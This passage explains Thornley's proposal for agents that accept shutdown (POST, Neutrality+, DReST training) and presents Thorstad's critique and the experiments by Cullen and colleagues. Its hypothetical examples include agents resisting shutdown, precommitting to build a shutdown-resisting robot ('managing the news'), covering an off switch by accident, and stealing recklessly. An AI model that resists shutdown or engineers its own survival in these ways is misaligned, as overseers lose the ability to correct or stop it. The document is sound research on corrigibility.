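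No single lifetime utility U can represent these choices. If a short run had the same U as both a long run and an improved version of that long run, the improvement would add nothing to U. The agent therefore has a separate utility function for each run length, and neither the additive nor the multiplicative form applies across lengths. The 2024 theorem about the button also does not apply to this agent, because the agent does not prefer what follows when the button stays unpressed to what follows when it is pressed.

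Thornley argues that such an agent, if capable, will not resist shutdown at random, because real actions seldom fix the length of a run. They only change the odds of different lengths, so a choice between resisting and allowing shutdown is a choice between two lotteries over the same set of lengths. He also expects that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to change their odds. For example, someone who likes five ice-cream flavours equally would not bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one.

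In Thornley's main example, the agent wants paperclips and can spend the first step either making one or resisting shutdown.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a one-step run | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in a one-step run | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of a two-step run | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips in a two-step run | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The additive agent resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. The POST agent compares runs of equal length, and allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in either case, so it always allows shutdown. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

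### Why its willingness to pay for survival is zero

Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better for short runs and the other for long ones. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 in the next step if it is still running. Thornley adds further conditions, including transitivity and another weak form of the independence axiom, and derives a stronger rule called Neutrality+. In the notation used here, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

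Σ q_T · E[U_T | a, T],

where U_T is its utility function for runs of length T, and q_T is a fixed weight for that length. An agent that maximises expected utility would replace q_T with the actual probability of length T given action a.

The designer sets the weights by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable gambles. In the investment example, the agent invests if the weight on the longer run is above one-third. The weights can match a realistic shutdown hazard, so the agent need not plan as if it will run forever. The agent can also hold accurate beliefs about how its actions affect that hazard, because it ignores those effects when choosing.

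Suppose the agent can give up x units of value to reduce an immediate risk of shutdown. Doing so lowers the total by x at every run length and leaves the weights unchanged. If utility is measured by total value, the agent's score falls by x times the sum of the weights. The agent will therefore give up nothing to reduce the risk, however valuable the rest of its run might be.

An agent that accepts shutdown can still avoid other dangers. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car has not been shut down. In his example, a robot will be switched off at step five whatever it does. Crossing a busy road gives it an even chance of totalling 4 or 0, while waiting guarantees 3, so it waits.

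An exception arises when a sacrifice made for survival changes the average value of runs of a given length. Suppose an agent's first two steps are worth 2 in total, and a coin toss will decide whether its third step is worth 0 or 3. Shutdown before the third step is likely only if that step is worth 3. The agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown in that case. The robot raises the average value of three-step runs from 2.5 to 3.33, because a larger share of them include a third step worth 3. If the agent weights two-step and three-step runs equally, it would give up as much as 0.42 to build the robot.

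Thornley calls this "managing the news". The agent must commit itself before it sees the result of the toss, because afterwards it again has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. He expects such commitments to require significant sacrifices and to be fairly easy to notice. The same averaging makes neutral agents violate the full independence axiom, because mixing two options with the same third lottery can change their average values for long runs by different amounts.

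An agent can also block shutdown by accident. If it builds a factory in the most convenient place and the factory happens to cover the off switch, the agent has avoided shutdown without giving up anything extra. Thornley proposes providing several switches, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance.

### Training agents to be neutral

The training method, DReST, gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent cannot see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it has to vary them by choosing at random.

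Thorstad describes tests by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins on small grids, where moving onto a button delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality as

−Σ P(T) · log₂ P(T),

where P(T) is how often the agent chose length T. With two possible lengths, the measure is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it never varies. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins collected with the most that anyone could collect in a run of the same length. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Cullen and colleagues also studied language models, for which random choice between lengths is a less familiar behaviour than giving a consistent answer.

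Thorstad objects that an agent can be fully useful by this definition and still collect less than it could. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the agent can collect both coins only in the longer run. An ordinary agent presses the button every time, while a neutral agent presses it half the time. If the short run yields one coin, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins instead of 2, but it still scores 100% for usefulness because it does as well as possible at each length. If the longer run yielded 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 instead of 100.

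The absolute loss can grow without limit, as Thorstad says, although a neutral agent with two possible run lengths always gets at least half of the maximum. Thornley's argument about deployment answers part of this objection, because an agent that can only shift the odds of each length does not choose between lengths at random. It does not answer the larger point, which is that a neutral agent will not give up anything to extend its run, even when its user would accept that sacrifice for the extra time.

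Thorstad compares the POST agent's reasoning to the bad argument that you should evade taxes because you will be richer whether or not you go to jail. This argument ignores that evading taxes makes jail more likely. Thornley anticipates the criticism and replies that the agent, unlike the taxpayer, has no preference between the outcomes whose odds it ignores. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but it does not help a user who does prefer one of those outcomes.

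### Fast work and safe work under the two proposals

Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents can be reckless. In his example, an agent can earn $1 honestly with a 1% chance of shutdown, or steal $2 with a 99% chance of shutdown. If it survives, it earns another $100 either way. An additive agent works honestly, because that earns $100 on average, while stealing earns $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns one more dollar whatever the length of the run.

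The earlier choice between fast and safe work shows more clearly how the two proposals differ. Suppose fast work pays $300 per completed period with a 20% hazard, and safe work pays $100 with a 10% hazard. The neutral agent's weights match a constant hazard of 10%, and each agent wants the money for itself. The table gives the sure amount that each agent considers as good as each kind of work, which for the neutral agent is its weighted average.

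| | Additive | Exponential, α = 0.01 | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast work, 20% hazard | $1,200 | $157 | $2,700 |
| Fast work, 60% hazard | $200 | $49 | $2,700 |
| Safe work, 10% hazard | $900 | $190 | $900 |
| Payment to remove a 1% immediate risk, on the safe plan | $9.00 | $5.53 | $0 |

The additive agent works fast when fast work has a 20% hazard and safely when that hazard rises to 60%. The exponential agent works safely in both cases, but if the payments per period were $3 for fast work and $1 for safe work, instead of $300 and $100, it would be almost risk-neutral and would work fast at the 20% hazard. The neutral agent always works fast, because fast work pays more at every run length.

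Making the neutral agent averse to risk within runs of equal length would not change its choice here, because once the length is fixed, neither plan involves uncertainty and fast work pays more. The designer has to reduce the value of fast work instead, by charging the agent more than $200 per period for the danger. Thornley fixes the stealing example the same way, by training the agent to value legal conduct, which lowers the utility of stealing until honest work is better at every length.

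This repair requires someone to notice which behaviour is dangerous. Thornley argues that people can learn this by trial and error, since a neutral agent will let them shut it down and retrain it after each mistake. This reply is strong when mistakes do little harm, such as wasting part of a computing budget, but much weaker when the first mistake does permanent damage, because shutdown comes too late to prevent it.
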